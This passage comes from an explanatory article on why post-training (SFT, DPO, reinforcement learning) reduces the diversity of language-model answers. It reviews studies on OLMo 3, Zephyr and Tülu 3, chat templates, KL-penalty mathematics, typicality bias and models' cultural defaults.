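Even when a favourite answer comes from the base model, post-training can make the alternatives rarer. Janus initially blamed RLHF for this, and early experiments seemed to support that view. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced diversity compared with SFT. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reduction affected both repeated answers to one prompt and answers to different prompts. West and Potts (2025) put their conclusion in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*.

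Neither result shows which stage removes the most variety. Comparing RLHF with SFT does not measure how much variety SFT had already removed, and a gap between base models and aligned ones could come from any stage. Later researchers blamed different stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues blamed DPO for the loss in stories, O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues blamed SFT in reasoning.

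### Three training routes from one base model

The published versions of OLMo 3 make it possible to compare stages along three training routes that start from the same base model. The Think route produces a model that reasons before it answers, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The third route, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model, and its six versions differ mainly in what the training rewards.

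Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, removed any reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The table shows how much each stage changed that distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
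|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (none) | (none) | −7 | 93% |

On average, SFT removed the most in both of the longer routes, but the averages mix very different tasks.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Conversations on contested topics | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
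| Real user requests | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| General instructions | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Questions that invite a misconception (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |

On the first four tasks, which are the most open-ended, SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety in both routes. DPO's large average loss in the Instruct route comes mainly from summaries, factual questions, mathematics and reasoning about code.

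Reinforcement learning changed diversity little on average, but it greatly reduced it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and one of the tasks it rewards directly. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%.

RL-Zero training often changed the answers very little, so the 93% of the variety it kept is less impressive than it looks. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model comparing their stories with the base model's chose each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on a base model can also narrow its answers severely, as when Zhao and colleagues' small models converged on one format for their solutions.

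### Does broader training data preserve variety?

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost so much variety at SFT because its training data were narrow. SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, so similar examples should produce similar answers. Think's 2.3 million examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

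This is a correlation, because the number of teachers was not the only difference. Instruct's examples also omitted the reasoning and included some in which the model calls other software. More importantly, Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, not from the base model. The first round of SFT reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%, leaving Instruct with a net loss of 38%.

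The recovery shows that SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it. Broader data may have caused the recovery, but Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect. The second round restored 89% of the diversity lost on TruthfulQA, but only 12% of that lost on stories and 13% on contested topics. Diversity fell further on real user requests and rose little or not at all for programs and answers to precise instructions. If broader data caused the recovery, it did little for the open-ended requests where people most want variety.

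Data may also explain why DPO removed more diversity in the Instruct route than in the Think route. The two routes used different preference data, and Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs of answers that a GPT model had judged. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little diversity left to lose, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed more than a third of what remained in Instruct and only about a tenth in Think.

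Both routes ended with roughly a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affect when diversity falls more than how far it eventually falls. Two routes that share their first round of SFT are weak evidence that diversity generally falls to the same level. A cleaner test of the teachers' role would fine-tune one base model on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from ten.

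### How much of the loss is fewer mistakes?

Some of the lost variety consisted of different mistakes, which no user will miss. Karouzos and colleagues' separate measurements of all answers and of correct ones show how much. If A is the average distance among all answers and C is the average distance among correct ones, the share of the fall that remains among correct answers is

share = (C_base − C_final) / (A_base − A_final)

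The table applies this formula to the published averages for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

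On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was among programs that didn't work. On IFEval, the correct answers lost almost as much variety as the whole set did.

Karouzos and colleagues report percentages that rank the tasks in the same order but differ from these ratios, most of all on MBPP, where they report only 38%. A separate measure that compares the structure of working programs also suggests considerable narrowing on MBPP, with the average distance falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct.

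The HumanEval result also needs some caution. The calculation requires at least two correct answers per problem, which the base model rarely produced. Its figure for correct answers therefore covers only the few problems it solved more than once, which were probably easy ones with fewer possible solutions.

The loss on stories can't be split this way, but a language model judge preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. Some of the variety that SFT removed was probably incoherent or unfinished writing, so the 56% and 49% losses overstate the loss of good stories.

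### The chat template

A trained model's output also depends on how software presents the request. Assistants normally receive a message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without this template. The nine tasks included completing stories, answering questions and recommending books.

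Without the template, the answers were more diverse in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story openings, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations, from 0.19 to 0.38. When Yun and colleagues asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item, its answers were mostly science headlines with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

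The markers themselves are only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones or keeping only the plain words "user" and "assistant" added little variety, while the bare request gave the most. Anything resembling a conversation seems able to trigger the behaviour the model learned in SFT, much as an assistant-style opening narrowed the base models' metaphors in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

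Removing the template can also make a model worse at following requests. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same instructions with and without a template. The first two rows below come from one trained model prompted in two ways.

| Training format | Request format | Diversity, writing prompts | Diversity, short stories | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
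| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Bare | 0.55 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare | Bare | 0.53 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

The base model scored 26% on GSM8K and 18% on IFEval, so without its template the fine-tuned model did about as badly as if it had never gone through SFT. Some of its extra variety may come from ignoring the request. The model trained without a template, however, performed at least as well as the templated model on both tests. It also wrote more varied stories, but on the short stories it gained only about a third as much diversity as the fine-tuned model did when its template was removed.

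The template may therefore add some narrowing beyond what the training examples cause. This evidence comes from one small model, and the effect reversed for travel and book recommendations, where the model trained with a template gave more varied answers when the request included the template.

Chat templates complicate any comparison between training stages. Researchers usually prompt a base model with plain text and an assistant model with a templated message, so the measured effect of SFT includes the effect of the template.

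### The case against preference training

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the collapse to DPO, unlike Karouzos and colleagues. Liu was studying a method that detects errors by sampling a model's answers to the same question several times and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

For 200 TruthfulQA questions, Liu drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 and sorted them into groups by spelling. The similarity of two answers is

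J = (character pairs found in both) / (character pairs found in either)

"River" and "rivers" share the letter pairs ri, iv, ve and er, and only "rivers" has rs, so their similarity is 4/5. Two answers with a similarity of at least 0.4 go in the same group, and less similar answers can end up in the same group if a chain of such matches links them. The main score is the share of questions for which all ten answers form a single group.

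Liu compared the stages of two assistants. One was Zephyr, built on the base model Mistral 7B, and the other was Tülu 3 8B.

| Stage | Zephyr: one group only | Zephyr: average groups | Tülu 3: one group only | Tülu 3: average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 9.28 | 0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0% | 9.02 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

(The last Tülu 3 version had also gone through reinforcement learning.)

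The evidence that DPO removes the most variety is the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% in Zephyr, or from three questions to eight. Chance could explain this rise, since a two-sided exact test would give p = 0.06 even if no other questions changed. The average number of groups is more informative here, and it fell by about the same amount at SFT (0.65) and DPO (0.62). In Tülu 3, it fell at SFT and then partly recovered.

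Liu has better evidence from the average entropy of the model's next-token choices, which fell from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after SFT and then to 0.776 after DPO. DPO therefore accounted for about 70% of the total fall. The lower entropy shows that the model became more certain of each token, but it doesn't show whether its answers expressed fewer ideas.

The spelling measure is also sensitive to length. When Liu let Qwen3-14B write up to 200 tokens instead of 40, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8%. The base model's share stayed near zero at every length, so post-training did reduce variety, but the 40-token limit greatly exaggerated the effect. Many of the questions also have one right answer. All ten answers about swallowing watermelon seeds stated that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, and more variety would not have made those answers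 more useful.

### Why the studies disagree

Liu's main score counts a question as collapsed only when all its answers fall into one group of similar answers. Suppose that SFT reduces ten groups to two and DPO reduces two to one. SFT has removed eight of the nine lost groups, but the whole collapse is counted under DPO. If the loss were measured by the average distance between answers, most of it would be counted under SFT.

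The result can also depend on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues also used a score that rises when answers contradict each other. For stories, it fell from 1.16 to 1.13 after Think's SFT and to 1.02 after Instruct's, so Instruct's SFT removed more variety by this measure. DPO then raised the score in both routes. On general instructions, Think's average embedding distance fell by more than half between the base model and the finished one, but its Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0.

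Which stage removes the most variety can depend on the model's training route, even when the questions and the measure stay the same. On TruthfulQA, which both studies used, SFT removed 66% of the base model's diversity in the Think route and DPO a further 13%. In the Instruct route, SFT removed 8% and DPO 48%. A researcher who tested only one route could therefore blame SFT or DPO, depending on the route. SFT also comes first, when there is the most variety to remove, and a study that leaves out the base model cannot measure the loss from SFT.

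Studies disagree less when they test the same model. For Tülu 3, Liu's average number of groups and the entropy of one-word answers in Parikh's census both fell most at SFT and ended slightly higher after the later stages. Fortier and colleagues also found that the model's longer answers were already very similar after SFT.

For open-ended requests, the evidence from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 suggests that SFT removes more variety than any other single stage, although part of that loss comes from the model learning to answer properly. DPO can sometimes remove about as much as SFT, as it did in Zephyr. These are all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the balance could differ in commercial assistants.

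## Why do preference training and reinforcement learning concentrate probability?

Preference training and reinforcement learning both make high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, a model may learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people would not, like the stories that always ended at a wedding party. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as its probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the version they had before this stage of training. A short calculation shows why this penalty often fails to preserve variety, even though it keeps the model closer to its more varied predecessor.

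### What the training aims for

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much that distance costs. The best possible distribution is

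π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. So maximizing reward under a KL penalty amounts to moving π towards one fixed target, π*. DPO is derived from the same solution.

Most explanations of mode collapse look for something that goes wrong in training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked instead whether the target is diverse in the first place. They compared the probabilities of two answers, a and b, because Z then cancels:

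π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b))/β]

### Small gaps in reward

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to call time a river or a thief, and a reward model scores the river 0.8 and the thief 0.7. With β at 0.1, the target distribution favours the river by 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.01, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so someone who asked a thousand times would probably never see the thief. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds are about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1.

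The KL penalty is too small to prevent this concentration. If the reference model had 100 equally likely metaphors, a model that used just one of them would incur a penalty of β ln 100, which is 0.046 when β is 0.01. A reward advantage of 0.1 outweighs that. A reward model will also seldom give two good stories exactly the same score, so even a meaningless difference can determine which one the target distribution favours. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models may have spread in this way, from a reward that only tended to favour them.

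*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The thief metaphor, at 22,000 to 1, meets that condition but is still too unlikely to help someone who wants a different metaphor.

These odds describe the target, and training may stop far short of it. In Parikh's tests, DPO changed the average share of the most common one-word answer by only a few percentage points. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying both by ten leaves the target unchanged. Some developers don't fix β. In the first study to use RLHF on language models, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, researchers set a target for the KL divergence, and software raised β whenever the model had moved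 too far. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Rare good answers stay rare

When two answers get the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. This is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. With a very weak penalty, the target is 75% A and 25% B. Both methods become more common, but A is still three times as common as B. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this target the filtered model, because sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers would produce it.

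With such yes-or-no rewards, β determines only the share of answers that are wrong. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the target is right 23% of the time when β is 1, and 90% of the time when β is about 0.23. This helps explain why developers choose weak penalties, and Dymetman notes that some now recommend dropping the penalty.

A rare answer can catch up with a common one only by earning more. The two become equally likely when

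R(b) − R(a) = β ln[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, answer a had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while answer b had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. According to the formula, the two answers are equally likely at a β of 0.13. The trained model gave both answers near that value, and switched from preferring a to preferring b between 0.15 and 0.10. At a β of 0.01, b is about 11 billion times as likely as a in the target distribution. A β that balances two good answers may therefore work only for that pair.

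### Would another KL penalty help?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty above, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence, and swapping the two models gives the forward one, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The usual intuition, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is that forward KL penalizes a model for missing anything the target distribution contains, so the model spreads out to cover all the modes. Reverse KL penalizes the model only where it places probability itself, so it can settle on one mode. Some researchers have therefore tried forward KL, hoping to preserve variety.

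GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from fitting a simple shape to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A flexible enough model can match both peaks whichever divergence it minimizes. The penalty also measures the distance to the reference model, while the intuition concerns the distance to the target. With a forward KL penalty, the best distribution is

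π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) arrives at the same condition on Λ. If two answers earn the same reward, their odds again stay as they were, so rare good answers remain rare. The table applies both solutions to the river and the thief, which differ in reward by 0.1.

| β | Odds for the river, reverse KL | Odds for the river, forward KL |
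|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. This somewhat understates the benefit of forward KL, since its odds grow far more slowly as the penalty weakens. Even so, at odds of 20 to 1, the river gets 95% of the answers with only a trivial advantage in reward.

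An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, does not remove the problem either. If it replaces the KL penalty, the target distribution is proportional to exp(R(y)/η), where η is the size of the bonus. This target no longer depends on the reference model, but the ratio of two responses' probabilities still grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards.

### Typicality bias

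In the account so far, two equally good answers keep their original odds relative to each other if they earn equal rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind NoveltyBench) argues that they usually don't earn equal rewards, because human raters have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text. It cites psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

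Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being probable:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution for reverse KL gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp[R_true(y)/β] × exp[(α/β) ln π_ref(y)]

The last factor equals π_ref(y) to the power α/β, so the result simplifies to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp[R_true(y)/β], with γ = 1 + α/β

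If several answers are equally good, only the first factor differs between them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, applied to whole answers rather than single tokens. The table shows three equally good answers that have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% under the reference model.

| γ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number of answers |
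|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 1.4 |

A weaker KL penalty amplifies the same bias, because γ depends on α/β. If α is 0.1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.025 moves the model from the second row of the table to the third.

### Do raters really prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each answer's probability under two large base models. They then used a regression to estimate how well the difference in probability predicted which answer people had rated more helpful.

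The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in typicality increased by one standard deviation, the odds that people preferred the more typical answer rose by 42% to 47%. In a regression on all 28,283 pairs that included correctness as a variable instead of holding it equal, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

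Four more preference datasets showed the same pattern. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the dataset and the base model. However, these comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters' preferences correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that raters prefer answers because they are typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or organization. A clear answer may be both easier for a model to predict and more helpful, in which case α partly measures quality. Factual correctness is also a poor guide to whether two stories or metaphors are equally good, and the bias would matter most for variety in such cases.

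The estimated α has to be adjusted for answer length before it goes into the formula for γ, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the total log-probability of the answer. If all answers are 100 tokens long, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.06, compared with 6.7 without the adjustment. With β at 0.01, the adjusted γ is 1.57. Typicality bias could therefore sharpen one-word answers a great deal but long stories hardly at all, unless the penalty is very weak.

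The derivation also uses the same model to measure typicality and to serve as the reference model in preference training. Typicality comes from a base model, but the reference model has usually been through SFT already. In that case the bias would multiply the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, which could raise or lower the probability of the SFT model's most likely answer. A more direct test would train one model on ordinary preference data and another on pairs chosen so that the preferred answer is no more typical than the rejected one.

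### When training overshoots the target

RLVR sometimes makes correct answers less varied relative to each other, which should not happen if equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They tried a range of values for β, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers.

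Most runs settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. The target might also put nearly all its probability on 1 if that original preference was strong enough, but when two answers are equally rewarded, it can never favour the one the original model found less likely. Any run that settled on 2 therefore must not have reached the target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the steps of training. They analyse a simplified model with a softmax over one adjustable score per answer and no KL penalty. Training raises the average reward, or expected return, by adjusting each score in small steps. An answer's advantage, A(y), is its reward minus the current average reward, and its score changes at the rate

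p(y) × A(y)

The probability p(y) appears because the model learns only from answers it produces, and it produces common answers more often. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets a larger boost, which makes it more common still and its next boost even larger.

In the earlier example, methods A and B both have an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The score for A therefore rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the score for B at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Following the equations further gives the last two rows of this table.

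| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Target with a very weak KL penalty | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Training until 10% of answers are wrong | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Training until 1% of answers are wrong | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Method B is as good as method A, yet nearly everything that the wrong answers lose goes to A.

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that maximizing expected return makes collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages approach zero, and the drift slows. If every answer earns the same reward from the start, there is no drift. Dymetman points out that every mixture of correct answers has the same expected reward. Training therefore favours some correct answers because of how it climbs towards that maximum, not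 strictly because of the objective. A KL penalty would also pull the odds back towards the reference model's, though only weakly if β is small.

In a small experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move across a grid to either of two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers. The program reached both destinations early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with 35 paths. The same may happen in language, since an idea that a model can phrase in many ways starts with more total probability than one it can phrase in only a few.

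When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, the program kept visiting both destinations. With the same change, a 4-billion-parameter language model found 44% of the valid solutions in a causal reasoning task, up from 16%. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, because giving rare answers more reward would increase variety no matter what had reduced it.

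According to Dymetman, training can also miss the target because the filtered model may be too complicated for a network to represent, while repeating a single correct answer is easy. Dymetman's example uses strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a string as correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model could see only the previous symbol, so it could not check the last one against the first. With β at 0.2, it gave 000, 111 and 222 a combined 97% of the probability, and with β at 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six correct strings.

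Real language models can use much more context than one previous symbol, so this exact limitation doesn't apply to them. But Dymetman found that a model able to represent the filtered distribution also collapsed under a weak penalty, which suggests that the training process also matters.

### Collapse without a reward

DPO can also fail in a way that the formula for its target doesn't cover. It trains on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, so a change that affects both equally has little effect on the loss. *ECHO* (2026) traces some collapses to a shift in the model's internal state that is nearly the same at every position and for both kinds of answer. Once the shift is large enough, it makes one token more likely than those the base model would have predicted, and the model's text degenerates even though it still ranks preferred answers above rejected ones. Penalizing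 the shift prevented this in training runs up to three times the usual length. This failure is more drastic than favoring one theme, but it shows that a model can do well on its training objective while its output collapses.

The larger gap in the theory concerns SFT, which has neither a reward nor a β. As *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows, SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence from the example answers to the model's own. If a kind of answer makes up a share a of the examples and a share b of the model's answers, that divergence is at least

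a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the KL divergence from the examples to the model, which penalizes the model for neglecting answers that are common in the examples. Suppose half the example metaphors about time mention a thief. The lowest possible divergence is zero if the model mentions a thief half the time and 1.6 nats if it does so 1% of the time, and it grows without bound as the model's share approaches zero. SFT should therefore reproduce the variety in its examples, but it removed about half of the variety in OLMo 3's stories.

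Examples from models that had already narrowed could explain some of that loss, but not the river metaphors in Fortier and colleagues' experiment, since none of the example metaphors used a river. The limit above applies only to prompts that the examples cover. On a new prompt, the model has to generalize, and it seems to favor outputs that were already likely under the base model.

Samanta and colleagues link this behaviour to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that SFT mainly teaches a base model which of its existing formats and abilities to use. The hypothesis fits the evidence, but unlike the formula for π*, it can't be used to predict which answer will dominate or by how much.

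## Which countries and cultures do the default answers come from?

Training concentrates probability on answers a model was already likely to give, and many of those answers belong to a particular part of the world. A model's cultural default is the country or culture its answers reflect when the prompt names none. For example, a model's story about a family dinner might show a family eating sushi in Ohio, with parents who treat their children as equals. The default can appear in the food, the setting and the values, and each needs its own test because they can come from different places.

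### Which places do models name?

Answers to "Name a country" were among the least predictable in the one-word census. The most common answer accounted for only 31%, and the models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada. Parikh found that the models named the United States just twice in 820 answers, whereas 66% of the Americans in the human norms named it first.

This doesn't show that models avoid America, because the Americans were naming their own country and models don't have one. The one-word instruction also discourages the answer "United States", as it did "Vincent van Gogh". The other categories in the census don't consistently favor one country. Toyota made up 94% of answers for car brands and Zeus 96% for mythological gods, but the most common inventor was Edison and the most common brand was Nike.

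Longer answers do lean towards Japan. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) compiled 1,320 questions about culture that mention no place, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and told eight models to choose the place themselves. The 10,560 English answers referred to Japan 2,893 times and to the United States 2,028 times. India came next with 695, while China had 367 and France 265.

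The countries that answers favor also depend on the topic. Across the study's 24 languages, excluding countries where the prompt's language is official, the United States led in geography and economics. Japan fell to third and fourth place only in politics and history.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people might also think of Japan when asked about traditional dances. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compares models with people. When asked to pick a successful country and write about it, 47% of people chose an Asian country, while each model did so in 57% to 100% of its answers. An African country was the choice of 8% of people, and Gemini 1.5 was the only model that ever chose one.

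The preference for Asia did not appear in lists of ten Olympic swimmers, where people named more Asian athletes than any model did. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people suggested English, while the models never did and favoured Portuguese or French.

Recommendations, by contrast, often favour American options. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT recommended American options more often than European ones in all eight topics tested, and more often than Asian ones in seven. Gemini also favoured American options overall. Among wine regions, the United States ranked first for ChatGPT and third for Gemini, often ahead of France, Italy and Spain. DeepSeek favoured European cities for weekend getaways.

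A model may therefore use Japan as an example of a culture and still recommend an American city for a weekend trip. The recommendation could be a sensible guess that an English-speaking user lives in the United States, but that would not explain the model's answer about wine.

### Which customs do models choose?

Naming a country draws attention to nationality. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested for a less obvious preference by asking about everyday life without mentioning any country. Each of its 304 questions about food, family or leisure came with four answers, each typical of a different culture, and the questions covered 12 cultures. Six models answered every question four times, with the options in a different order each time.

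Some cultures appeared among the options more often than others, so the researchers adjusted for this:

share(c) = [selections(c) / appearances(c)] / Σₖ [selections(k) / appearances(k)]

The average share was 18.2% for the United Kingdom and 17.0% for the United States, or about 35% together. An equal split would have given each culture 8.3%. China and South Korea each got just under 10%, and Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3.0% each. If every culture had appeared equally often, these shares would mean that models chose the British answer about 55% of the time it was available and the Ethiopian answer about 9% of the time.

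This is a clear preference, but much weaker than the preference for oaks among trees. The effective number of cultures ranged from 9.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 10.6 for Gemma 3n, out of a possible 12. Each question offers only four cultures, which limits how low this number can go. Even a model that ranked all 12 cultures and always chose the highest available would have an effective number of about 5.5.

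Japan was not one of the 12 cultures, so these results don't contradict the lean towards Japan, but they show that it doesn't extend to East Asia in general, at least when British and American options are available.

Arora and colleagues also added a one-line cultural fact about each of the four options. The models' choices hardly changed. The largest difference was 0.018, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the preference is deeply entrenched, because facts about all four options give a model no particular reason to switch to any of them.

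### Where do models set their stories?

A story can assume a setting without naming it. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, looked for such assumptions inside Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to a recognisable concept. One feature responds to olives and olive oil, and is unusually active in text about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

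The researchers fed the model about 200 statements about each of 22 countries and selected the features that best distinguished the countries. Averaging those features' activity gave a profile for each country. They then gave the model creative writing prompts that named no culture, and compared each response with every profile:

similarity(y, c) = cos(a(y) − μ, p(c) − μ)

where a(y) is the feature activity for response y, p(c) is the profile of country c, and μ is the average of all the profiles. The closest profile was the American one for 33.1% of responses and the British one for 26.9%. An even split would have given each country about 4.5%. Two other models showed similar trends.

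The closest profile is only indirect evidence of a story's setting. Even a story with no cultural detail has a closest profile, which might be the American one just because the statements about America were less distinctive. The choice of countries also affects which profile is closest. Seven of the 22 countries are mainly English-speaking, with England and Scotland listed separately from the United Kingdom, and none is in South America or sub-Saharan Africa.

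Gemma internally represents far more cultures than its unprompted stories draw on. Khanuja and colleagues removed the country names from the statements and trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy score (macro-F1) was 53%, against 4.5% for guessing.

Even when a story has an American setting, its characters may come from elsewhere. *StereoTales* (2026) reports where characters come from in stories by 23 models. With English prompts, 37.4% of the characters came from Latin America and 33.3% from North America. East Asia, which is prominent when models choose a country to discuss, accounted for only 2.5%.

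These percentages leave out characters whose origin was unclear. A story set in Ohio is more likely to mention that someone comes from Mexico than that someone comes from Ohio, so the count may miss many Americans. The researchers suggest that post-training may have led models to include more Americans of Latin American origin, in which case many of these characters would still live in the United States.

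*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models' English is also mostly American when the prompt doesn't specify a variety.

### Whose values do the answers express?

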